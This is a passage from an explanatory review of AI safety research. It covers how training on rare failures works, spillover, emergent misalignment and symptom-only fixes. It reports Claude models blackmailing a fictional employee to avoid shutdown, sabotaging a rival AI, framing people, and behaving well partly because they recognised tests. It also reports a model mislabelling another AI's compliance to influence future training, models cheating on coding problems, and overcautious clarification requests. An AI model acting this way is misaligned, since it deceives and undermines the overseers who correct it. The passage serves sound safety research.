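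The proposed method searches all possible environments for one in which the current system would cause a catastrophe. If the search finds one, the developer adds the transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and searches again. The developer deploys the system only when the search finds nothing. A state therefore affects training if the search finds it, however rarely it occurs in ordinary use. The penalty can be as small as −1 because training continues until the system stops making the mistake.

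The number of possible environments grows exponentially, so nobody can search them all. A practical substitute is adversarial training, in which a second learner acts as the environment and earns a reward for provoking catastrophes. But if each new failure takes twice as long to find as the last, the real world will eventually produce failures that the adversary never found.

The oracle can also be wrong. A person may judge a weak system well enough, but a powerful system could take catastrophic actions that look harmless. Christiano proposes using a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system it judges, which requires solving another hard problem first.

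### Choosing among risky policies

*Online Learning 2*, a post describing an idea of the researcher Jessica Taylor, turns this into a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. Each option is a complete policy, and the payoff of policy i on input x is

M(x, i) = R(x, i) − C(x, i) ÷ τ,

where R is the reward, C is the risk of catastrophe, and τ is the risk tolerance. If τ is one in a million, a certain catastrophe costs 1,000,000. The learner first tries out policies in a setting where catastrophes do no harm, such as a simulation, and then chooses one for real use.

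If the learner samples inputs as they occur in ordinary use, a standard algorithm needs a number of trials proportional to

K × (b + 1 ÷ τ)² ÷ ε²,

where K is the number of policies, b is the largest reward, and ε is how far from the best policy the choice may be. If b is 1 and τ is one in a million, the squared term is about a trillion.

Taylor proposes sampling from a guess about which inputs are dangerous for each policy, correcting for this with importance weights, and capping the penalty. This replaces 1 ÷ τ in the formula with a × (b + ε). The constant a measures the quality of the guess, which must give each input at least 1/a of the probability that a perfect guess would give it. If a is 100 and ε is 0.1, the squared term is about 12,000, some 80 million times smaller than with 1 ÷ τ.

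The cap doesn't change which policies are good enough, because at least one policy is assumed to carry no risk, and any policy whose penalty reaches the cap is already worse than that one. In this model, a rare correction is valuable mainly because it improves the guess about where the danger lies. If a correction reveals a danger that had almost no probability under the guess, the true a is larger than the developer assumed, and the guarantee no longer applies.

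The other assumptions are also demanding. The learner must know how often each input occurs in ordinary use, its guess must be adequate for every policy, and exploration must be harmless. The post notes that this last assumption would fail if an AI system escaped its simulation.

A later version of the model removes the fixed mix of inputs and the separate exploration phase. At each step, an adversary sets the rewards and risks after seeing how likely the learner is to choose each option. The learner then either checks the option it chose, which reveals the reward and risk but earns nothing, or acts on it without seeing the result. The learner needs estimates of how often to check. These may be too high but never too low, and their total may exceed the ideal by at most a constant factor. At least one option must also always be safe.

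Under these assumptions, the learner's regret and its number of checks both grow in proportion to T^(5/6) over T steps, however small τ is. Ignoring constants, that means checking about 10% of a million steps or 1% of a trillion. In practice, a safe option isn't always available, because a car in moving traffic can't do nothing the way a chatbot can stay silent.

### Asking a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the learner ask a mentor instead of trying dangerous actions. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The objective is the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. If every payoff is 0.9999, the average is also 0.9999, but the product over 10,000 steps is about 0.37. A single payoff of 0 makes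 the product 0.

The learner never sees these payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only by asking the mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. Plaut and colleagues want the gap between the mentor's and the learner's overall chances of avoiding catastrophe to shrink to zero as the number of steps T grows. They want the share of steps on which the learner asks to shrink to zero as well.

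The learner also needs some way to apply an answer to other states. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that the mentor's action in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

Here μ is the payoff, m(x) is the mentor's action in state x, and L is a constant. If L is 0.5 and two states are 0.01 apart, using one state's answer in the other changes the chance of catastrophe by at most half a percentage point.

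Even with this assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible in general. The proof places the states on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the learner can't use the mentor's answer in one section to work out the safe action in another. With 10,000 sections and an L of 1, a wrong action has an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000. Suppose the learner has asked the mentor for the safe action in 1,000 sections and guesses in the rest. Over 1,000,000 steps, it makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 0.001%, while the mentor would have been certain to avoid it.

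No single mistake in this example is very dangerous, but every section needs its own correction, as if the learner had thousands of unrelated local faults. A learner that asks at a vanishing share of steps can't discover them all.

The positive result therefore requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. One version requires the class to have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of states for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. It also requires that the states not be too concentrated in any small region. Another allows any sequence of states but requires a stricter measure of simplicity, the Littlestone dimension, to be finite.

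The algorithm keeps a weight on each candidate policy and lowers it when that policy disagrees with the mentor. At each step, it usually picks a policy at random according to these weights. It takes the action that policy proposes if the mentor chose the same action in a nearby state, and otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks at random on some steps to keep the weights up to date. Learning the weights limits how many mistakes it makes, and asking about unfamiliar states limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

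These guarantees get much weaker as the number of features describing a state, n, increases. The gap in safety shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, these are the values after 1,000,000 steps:

| Features | Gap in the chance of avoiding catastrophe | Share of steps with a question |
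|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

The learner is also only about as safe as its mentor, who may have little experience of rare states.

### When similar states need different actions

A stopped school bus with its red lights flashing can look almost the same on camera as one with its lights off, yet a driver has to treat them differently. If a learner classifies the two states as similar, it may apply the feedback it received on one to the other without requesting more.

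In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) consider spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar cancer risk. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a learner that measured similarity by size alone would violate local generalization. They argue that in that case a better description of the states would place the two spots far apart. The learner needs only a reliable way to tell that a state is unfamiliar, not the description.

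This is a reasonable defence of the theorem, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. Designers must know which small differences matter before they can build a measure that reflects them, and they often learn this from a rare correction. The same paper extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward, but according to the paper, its algorithm needs perfect distances between states and isn't ready for practical use.

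Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove this with a mentor who takes one action in a single small section of the line and the other action everywhere else. Any mistake is now certain to cause catastrophe. If there are 10,000 sections and the learner asks about 1,000 of them, it has at most a 10% chance of finding the special one. Otherwise, it will almost certainly make a mistake, either by treating the special section like the rest or by guessing wrongly where it is. The mentor's rule is very simple, but that isn't enough to protect the learner.

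When a correction comes in a rare state that looks ordinary, the evaluator should therefore test close variants. For the school bus, these would include different lighting, a partly hidden stop arm and a bus that has just switched its lights off. If the right action differs between two states that the system treats as similar, the developer has to change how the system represents them or make it ask for help in both.

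### Why severity shouldn't decide everything

If a rare failure is as bad as 1,000 ordinary errors, eliminating all 50 is worth up to 50,000 extra ordinary errors. The developer would accept a repair that made the chatbot fail on an additional 5% or so of ordinary requests. If a rare failure is worse than about 20,000 ordinary errors, a chatbot that refuses every request has a lower expected loss than the current one, assuming each refusal is as bad as an ordinary error.

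That assumption is especially doubtful in rare states. Refusing to talk to a caller in crisis could be a grave failure, so developers need to count the harm from excessive caution too. Caution can also prevent a system from learning that the caution was unnecessary. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner with no mentor that can either act or safely abstain. When it abstains, it learns nothing about what acting would have done. They prove that if every state is sufficiently unfamiliar, the learner has no safe way to discover whether acting would help, and they conclude that it should always abstain.

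Very small probabilities cause a different problem. Suppose somebody proposes a failure with a probability of one in a trillion per request and a cost of 10^15. Its expected cost is 1,000 per request, compared with 0.052 for everything else in the running example. No feasible test could check that probability, yet the guess would determine every decision. If somebody else put the cost at 10^18, the failure would count 1,000 times as much, without any new evidence.

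Liaw and Plaut prove an extreme version of this result. In their model, the harm from acting has no upper limit and can grow with a state's distance from familiar ones. If the average distance is infinite, a learner that always acts on its first step can have an infinite expected loss, whatever it does afterwards. They take this as an argument for caution, which is right when a safe alternative exists. But if every available action could conceivably lead to unlimited harm, expected loss gives no basis for choosing between them.

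CVaR doesn't solve this problem, because it limits how much weight a case gets but not how large its loss can be. If the average loss is infinite, so is CVaR. Inflated losses don't affect a limit on the probability of catastrophe, though that limit still depends on the probability estimate. Capping the loss also works, and when a safe option exists, Taylor's model suggests setting the cap just high enough that the safe option is chosen. Without a safe option, setting the cap is a judgement about harm, and the developer should check whether the decision changes when the cap is ten times higher or lower.

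## Does a correction in one kind of state change behaviour in others?

A system uses the same parameters across states, so training on a correction in one state can change behaviour in others. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, call such unintended changes spillover. A change in another state is welcome if the system was making the same mistake there, but harmful if it was already handling that state well.

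### A linear example

Suppose a system's output is a weighted sum of the features of its input, and a correction requires the output on a rare input u to rise by d. Many changes to the weights would achieve this. The smallest one shifts the output on any other input v by

shift on v = d × (u · v) ÷ |u|²,

where u · v multiplies the matching features of u and v and adds up the results, and |u|² is u · u.

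Suppose the features of a message are its signs of distress, requests for a fact and amount of computer code. The rare message is u = (3, 1, 0), and d is 1. Then |u|² is 10, and the smallest change to the weights is (0.3, 0.1, 0).

| Other message | Features | Shift in output |
|---|---|---|
| One request for a fact | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |
| Twenty requests for facts | (0, 20, 0) | 2 |
| A coding question | (0, 0, 5) | 0 |

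The message with twenty requests shifts twice as much as the corrected one, although it shows no distress. The formula doesn't include how often a message occurs. If 99.9% of messages contain one request for a fact and 0.1% are like u, about 99% of the total shift is in the common messages.

Changing the weights by (1/3, 0, 0) would have avoided this spillover. It also raises the output on u by 1, but it leaves the output on every message without distress unchanged. This change is slightly larger than the smallest one (0.333 compared with 0.316). Ordinary gradient descent doesn't produce it because every step moves the weights along the features of the corrected message.

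### Why small updates can still spill over

In a neural network, the gradient at an input plays the role of the features. It lists how much the output on that input would change with each parameter. Gradient descent changes the parameters by combinations of the gradients at the fine-tuning examples. The set of all such combinations is called the tangent space of those examples.

Awasthi and colleagues consider a step of fixed length in each direction within this space, and calculate the average squared change it would cause in the outputs on some other group of inputs. The smallest such average is γ², and γ is the tangent-space overlap. If γ is above zero, every direction open to fine-tuning changes behaviour in the other group. They prove that

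spillover ≥ c × (γ × r ÷ σ)².

Spillover here is half the average squared change in the other group's outputs. The corrections require a change of size r, a step of length 1 can change the outputs on the fine-tuning examples by at most σ, and c is a constant. In the linear example, if the other group contains only messages with one request for a fact, γ² is 0.1, r is 1 and σ² is 10. The squared term is then 0.01, the square of the 0.1 shift in the table.

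The theorem covers training with squared error that continues until the model fits every correction. It assumes that there are far fewer corrections than parameters, that no correction's gradient is a linear combination of the others, and that the gradients stay nearly constant as the parameters change. The bound weakens as the number of corrections grows, because a larger tangent space is more likely to contain a direction that barely affects the other group.

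Keeping the parameters close to where they started isn't enough to prevent side effects, though developers often try this, for example with a low learning rate or a penalty on movement. The proof shows that the parameters have to move by at least r ÷ 2σ to fit the corrections. If they stay close to the start, nearly all of that movement lies within the tangent space, so the small size of the update is part of the reason that spillover must occur.

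Awasthi and colleagues tested linear models and simple non-linear ones, the most complex of which had a single attention layer. They trained each model on two artificial populations, changed the labels of 8 to 100 samples from one population, fine-tuned on those samples, and measured how much the outputs on the other population changed. With 32 samples, the average squared change in the attention model's outputs was 0.006 when the two populations' inputs varied along separate directions and 0.149 when they varied along the same ones. Penalizing parameter movement kept the parameters closer to their starting values, but the outputs on the other population still changed a lot when the input directions overlapped heavily.

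Awasthi and colleagues also spread the second population's inputs farther from the first, and spillover increased, much as the message with twenty requests shifted most in the linear example. An evaluator who checks only the states that most resemble the corrected one could therefore miss the largest changes. They acknowledge that further study is needed to confirm that overlap explains spillover in real language models.

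### Emergent misalignment

The best-known spillover in language models is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions that weren't about code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions Betley's team had selected for showing interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions the team had registered in advance.

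In a control experiment, the model trained on the same insecure code, but the users in the training examples had asked for it, for instance for a computer-security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned. One interpretation is that insecure code teaches a general tendency to harm users only when users didn't ask for it. A referee in the paper's published *Peer Review File* suggested more modestly that the educational requests were a strong cue that overrode the effect. Under either interpretation, what a model learns from an answer depends on the accompanying request. This matters for rare corrections because the right reply in a rare state may be wrong almost everywhere else. If a training example shows a chatbot ending a conversation but leaves out the threat that justified it, the chatbot may learn to end conversations more generally.

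Insecure code is one of many kinds of training data that can cause misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. Every incorrect dataset caused misalignment, and none of the correct ones did. For example, after training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model.

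They propose that the model uses some of the same internal features across subjects. They found one that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Training on bad advice strengthens this feature because a stronger feature makes the bad advice more probable, but it also makes other bad behaviour more probable.

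Most of these experiments used only bad examples for training. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in a set of 6,000, even mild misalignment required 75% insecure code or 25% incorrect health advice. A few mistaken corrections among thousands of sound ones are therefore unlikely to have such a broad effect, though Wang and colleagues caution that deliberate poisoning can work with much smaller shares. The risk is greater if a developer fine-tunes only on rare corrections, or repeats them until they make up much of the data.

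This spillover is also easy to reverse. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), 120 examples of secure code brought the misalignment rate of the insecure-code model back to 0%. Wang and colleagues reduced it to 0.5% with correct health advice, but the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

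### How often training spreads this way

Betley and colleagues later found that training a model to use outdated bird names made it answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. *Weird Generalization is Weirdly Brittle* (April 2026) found that such effects appear only for particular models and datasets, and that simple interventions remove them.

Schreiber and Goldstein reached a similar conclusion about insecure code. They fine-tuned twelve open models on secure and insecure code, and counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version gave significantly worse answers than the secure one. Two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, met this standard in both training runs. The misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned the task. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least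 90% of what the model had learned about writing insecure code. GPT-4o also became misaligned, and a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the effect.

The same precautions worked less well for reckless medical advice, which caused significant misalignment in all twelve models. Early stopping never avoided this without losing more than a tenth of the trained skill. This is partly because the test questions were about harm and safety, which is close to what the training data taught. Larger models were also affected more, for both code and medicine, so tests on small models may underestimate the effect in the largest ones.

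The effect of training on behaviour in other states can also depend on the model's stage of development. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to snapshots of a model from different points in its pre-training. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. If a correction affected only the intended states in one version of a model, a developer can't assume it will do the same in the next.

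These results suggest that emergent misalignment can be avoided in many cases, but they don't show that spillover is rare. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested whether models repeated common falsehoods, and more runs got worse on that test than on their misalignment test. Only 5 of the 15 affected runs got worse on both, so an evaluator who uses only one test can miss side effects.

### How a rare personality spread goblins

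Spillover has also occurred in ChatGPT, from a reward that was meant to be harmless. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

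The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with it as without it. The cause was a reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without those words.

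OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet during training, mentions without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. OpenAI attributes this to transfer from the Nerdy training. It also describes a feedback loop in which the model wrote more answers with creatures in them, some of its answers became examples for later fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning strengthened the habit. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing the two words.

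Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 reduced mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5, which had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered that personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress them. Turning off the state in which a habit began is not enough once examples of the habit have entered the general training data. A correction made in a rare state could spread in the same way. If a developer rewards a chatbot for an unusually cautious tone in crisis conversations and then reuses its answers as training data, the tone could reach conversations where it is unhelpful.

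We can't tell from OpenAI's account how much of the spread came from shared parameters and how much from reused data. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ruled out reused data by training the goblin habit directly into small models, each under one fixed instruction. One version of Qwen3-4B, trained under "You are a helpful assistant", used the word in 56% of its answers under that instruction and 39% under others. The habit can therefore spread widely without a feedback loop from reused data.

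### What makes a correction spread

Zhao and colleagues repeated this with four behaviours, fifteen instructions and two models, producing 120 fine-tuned models. Before training, they measured how far each instruction moved the model's internal activity from its usual state. The further an instruction moved it, the less the behaviour learned under that instruction tended to spread. The average correlation between this distance and how confined the behaviour was to its instruction was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

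A correction in a rare state may therefore spread more to other states if the model processes that rare state much like an ordinary one. For example, the model may process an unusual medical question almost the same way as a common one, but may process a long role-play differently. Zhao and colleagues varied only fixed instructions, so it is still unknown whether the pattern holds for contexts that build up over a conversation.

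Zhao and colleagues found that earlier training without special instructions could make a model's later lessons spread more, even when the two lessons taught different behaviours. The form of the training data also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on human-written stories about villains did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning them on the same content rewritten as instructions and replies did. Corrections usually take the form of instructions and replies, since an overseer writes what the assistant should have said.

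How strongly a model learns a behaviour also affects how far it spreads. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and tested them on others. The rates followed a simple rule,

z(other subject) ≈ a + b × z(trained subject),

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope b measures how strongly the behaviour carries over, and a is a constant for each pair of subjects. Suppose a is −1 and b is 0.63. When the rate in the trained subject rises from 50% to 84%, the rate in the other subject rises from 16% to about 36%. If b is 0.37, it rises only to about 26%.

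Weight decay and low-rank updates, two common ways of restraining training, barely changed the slope. They reduced spillover mainly by making the model learn less in the trained subject, which is consistent with the theory of Awasthi and colleagues. Choosing which layers to update did change the slope. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 if they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 if they updated only the last three. But flattery spread almost completely whichever layers they updated, so whether this remedy works depends on the behaviour.

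Another way to limit spillover is to penalise changes to behaviour that should stay the same, as Zhao and colleagues did for the model's answers when no special instruction is present. With this penalty, the goblin habit trained under "You are a helpful assistant" still appeared in 61% of answers under that instruction, but in 4.5% of answers under other instructions. In a separate test with reinforcement learning, models learned to cheat on coding problems about half the time without the penalty and almost never with it. They solved about as many problems either way.

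The penalty can preserve mistakes, as can replay that matches an earlier model's outputs, so it suits a fault confined to one kind of state better than one shared across several. A developer should apply it only in states where the current behaviour is known to be good.

People are not very good at predicting spillover by reading the training data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to produce 6,575 datasets that look ordinary but cause unexpected behaviour elsewhere. Leading AI models predicted the side effects better than people did. The search selected datasets for being surprising, so the count doesn't measure how common such effects are. But the datasets do show that corrections that look harmless still need testing.

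### Corrections that teach good behaviour

Most of these experiments taught models something bad, but the theory of Awasthi and colleagues also applies to sound corrections because it measures only how much outputs change, not whether they improve. A sound correction can therefore spill over as easily as a bad one if it requires an equally large change in similar directions, and the spillover may or may not be an improvement.

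Some corrections improve behaviour beyond the cases used in training. *SecPI* (2026) trained models to write secure code and divided the security weaknesses into two families, one involving malicious input and the other unsafe use of memory. Training on either family substantially improved security on the other. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) tested a narrower kind of transfer, to new examples of the same weaknesses. The improvements often carried over, but how far depended on the programming language, the model and the example. Both results show transfer within secure coding, which is a much smaller step than transfer from code to general ethics.

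OpenAI's reversal of emergent misalignment is the clearest case of a correction improving behaviour well beyond its training examples, but corrections may usually achieve less. GPT-4o had behaved well before it was trained on insecure code, so the 120 examples only had to restore its earlier behaviour. A correction in a rarely visited state often has to teach the model something it has never done reliably. The results from models trained on correct advice don't settle whether corrections generalise widely. GPT-4o already gave almost no misaligned answers on these tests, so the tests could hardly have detected a broad improvement.

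Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't show that a few good corrections will make a model good in general, especially since safety training often fails to spread beyond the cases it covers. The evidence does justify checking for both possibilities. For the helpline chatbot that falsely claimed to have checked opening hours, that means testing whether the false claims have stopped elsewhere and whether the chatbot now denies checks it really made.

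## When does training on a rare failure remove only the symptom?

When a system fails in a rare state, developers often train it on similar examples. If the cause of the failure also acts in other states, this training may correct the behaviour that overseers saw without removing the cause. The most detailed account of this problem is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It compares several ways of stopping Claude from blackmailing people in staged tests, and checks which of them also improved its behaviour elsewhere.

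### Blackmail in staged dilemmas

In these tests, known as honeypots, the model works as an agent at a fictional company and gets an opportunity to do something unethical in pursuit of a goal. In the best-known one, it learns from company emails that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it can threaten to reveal. Other honeypots offer a chance to sabotage a competing AI's research or frame someone for a crime. The Claude 4 models, and models from other companies, often took these opportunities. In its report on a later model, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic wrote that it had never seen Claude do anything comparable in real use.

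Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for this behaviour. Claude's safety training might have rewarded it by accident. Training in other skills might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that in these situations the model fell back on what it had learned from internet text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. They concluded that the gap was mostly responsible.

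Their main evidence is that the safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the honeypots required the model to use tools such as email on its own. The model also misbehaved much more in a research-sabotage test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. That would make sense if the model had learned good behaviour for one character rather than for AI systems in general.

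The evidence against the other explanations is weaker. Further reinforcement learning improved a smaller model's behaviour without a new remedy, which would be surprising if reinforcement learning had caused the problem. But this run used only tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it is poor evidence about whether training in other skills contributed.

### Near-copies of the test, and other remedies

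The researchers began by training almost directly on the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to the honeypots, and the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model turned down the opportunity to misbehave. Average misbehaviour on three honeypots fell only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions in the model's prompt, for example to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training. The model's actions in the examples were no better than before, but it now explained them in ethical terms, and misbehaviour after training fell to about 3%.

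In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the model. In one example, a security specialist at a power company asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The chatbot, which uses no tools and has nothing to gain, discusses the trade-offs and recommends that the company's own staff decide.

| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour on honeypots |
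|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with good actions and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies with good actions and ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice achieved the same result as the near-copies with about one twenty-eighth as much text, but the two differed in more than subject. Claude had rewritten all the advice, but not the near-copies, to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should think and behave. Without that rewrite, the advice reduced misbehaviour only to 19%, worse than the simplest near-copies achieved. The quality of the reasoning therefore seems to have mattered more than how much the training text differed from the test.

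Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents discussing the constitution and on stories about AI characters that behave well, neither of which gave the models conversations to imitate. The stories did not target blackmail. In a separate experiment, training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling when the collection of documents reached 350 million tokens, so this method needs far more text than the advice did.

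In the most direct test of the suspected gap, the researchers changed the format of existing safety tasks. They kept each user's harmful request the same but added descriptions of tools and made the system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) longer and more varied. The tools were never useful, yet the model improved faster on the honeypots. The effect was small, and the new system prompts may explain part of it.

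### Which gains carried over

On the honeypots, training on the larger set of near-copies looks as good as training on the advice. But in an automated assessment, where another AI model sets up many kinds of situation and looks for misbehaviour, the model trained on advice had the best overall score, and training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour.

Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Of these, it trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on near-copies. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

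The gains from constitution documents extended to the automated assessment and lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues report the effect of the added tools only on the honeypots, which already differed from the training tasks, where a person was always present.

Anthropic designed the remedies, the honeypots and the assessment, and it experimented mainly on models that it has since replaced, so a similar result from another lab is useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on single-turn advice and tested it in four settings unlike that data, including long conversations with a deluded user and email tasks that threatened the model's autonomy. Behaviour improved in all four, though sometimes only mildly.

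A model that blackmails less may still have the broader problem. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in later models. In one experiment, models had to label whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls when the prompt said that the correct label would help train future models not to refuse, and in 3.3% when the prompt reversed that consequence.

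The researchers chose cases that Claude models tend to care about, so 74.4% is not a typical error rate. But the two prompts differed only in the consequence, which should not affect the label. Training Claude in ethical reasoning may have reduced blackmail without reducing its willingness to follow its own moral judgement over its instructions. It may even have increased that willingness, but the experiment did not test this.

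### How training on a test weakens it

An evaluator runs a staged test to learn about situations outside it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a repair has removed the underlying fault, and that a model passes the test 99% of the time without the fault and 10% of the time with it. A pass then raises the probability that the fault is gone to 91%. Now suppose the developer trains on near-copies of the test, so that even a model with the fault passes 95% of the time. A pass then raises the probability only from 50% to 51%.

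Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows one way training can remove only the symptom. On 100 honeypots very similar to its training data, it never misbehaved, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the scenario seemed to be a test. When Anthropic suppressed internal features related to fakery, fiction and testing, misbehaviour rose to as much as 8 or 9%, compared with about 11% for the unmodified Claude Sonnet 4. Suppressing random features caused no misbehaviour. The good result therefore seems to have depended partly on the model recognising the test.

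Recognition doesn't explain all of the improvement. On a test about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing only 10% of the time, and suppressing the same features never made it misbehave. It is also unclear how much the near-copies contributed, because the features became more active over a training process that included many other things.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the other model that Anthropic trained on near-copies, also often recognised the honeypots. The software developer Simon Willison quotes its system card, in which Anthropic declined to publish full honeypot results because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations. The company had lost a measurement it had used for earlier models.

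In its risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic warns that tests are worse at predicting behaviour in new circumstances when they closely resemble the training data. It says it generates many new scenarios for each assessment and did not build near-copies of public tests for training. Keeping tests and training data distinct matters most for rare failures, because an evaluator may have only one good test and no easy way to build another.

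### Does teaching the reasons work elsewhere?

One example of good behaviour is usually consistent with many reasons for it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one model on documents that attributed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to support for America. They then fine-tuned both models on the same conversations, which expressed these preferences. The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

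The same method, combining explanatory documents with example conversations, reduced misbehaviour on honeypots from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. At the scale of the main experiment, neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much. However, one of the models did about as well without the documents when it was trained on enough example conversations that included written reasoning.

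OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, also from 2026, found much less transfer. Midtraining is an extra training stage between general pretraining and the final stages. OpenAI made three versions of a model similar in size to its o4-mini. It midtrained one on about 340 million tokens of documents about AI systems choosing well, midtrained another on a similar amount about AI systems choosing badly, and gave the third no midtraining. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions ranked as expected. On most of the more realistic chat tests, the two midtrained versions behaved about equally well, and on agent tasks the three did not differ significantly on average.

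OpenAI's result is good evidence against assuming that text about well-behaved AI will produce good behaviour in general. But OpenAI tested only documents describing an AI choosing between a good and a bad action in a fictional scenario. It also deliberately left out safety training, whereas Li and colleagues got their large effect by adding example conversations. And in OpenAI's blackmail test, contrary to its overall result, the version with documents about good choices did best.

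In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues studied selective generalization, which means teaching a model something useful without making its behaviour worse elsewhere. In one experiment, they trained a small model on problems about greatest common divisors. Whenever a user in the training data proposed an answer, it was correct and the model agreed. The model got better at mathematics, but it also began to agree with wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine. The researchers then added examples in which the model corrected false claims about capitals. The model still agreed with wrong answers about divisors, and only corrections about divisors could stop that.

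In their experiments, mixing in good examples was not enough, because the model learned those examples without learning the general behaviour. Giving the examples enough weight to prevent the damage made the model worse at the skill it was supposed to learn. The best of the seven methods they tried penalised changes to the model's predictions on the good examples, similar to the penalty Zhao and colleagues used against the goblin habit. So giving extra weight to a few similar corrections is a poor substitute for using varied ones.

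The training examples also have to be truly varied. Google DeepMind tried to teach a model to take appropriate initiative by training it on examples in which it asked for clarification of vague questions. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

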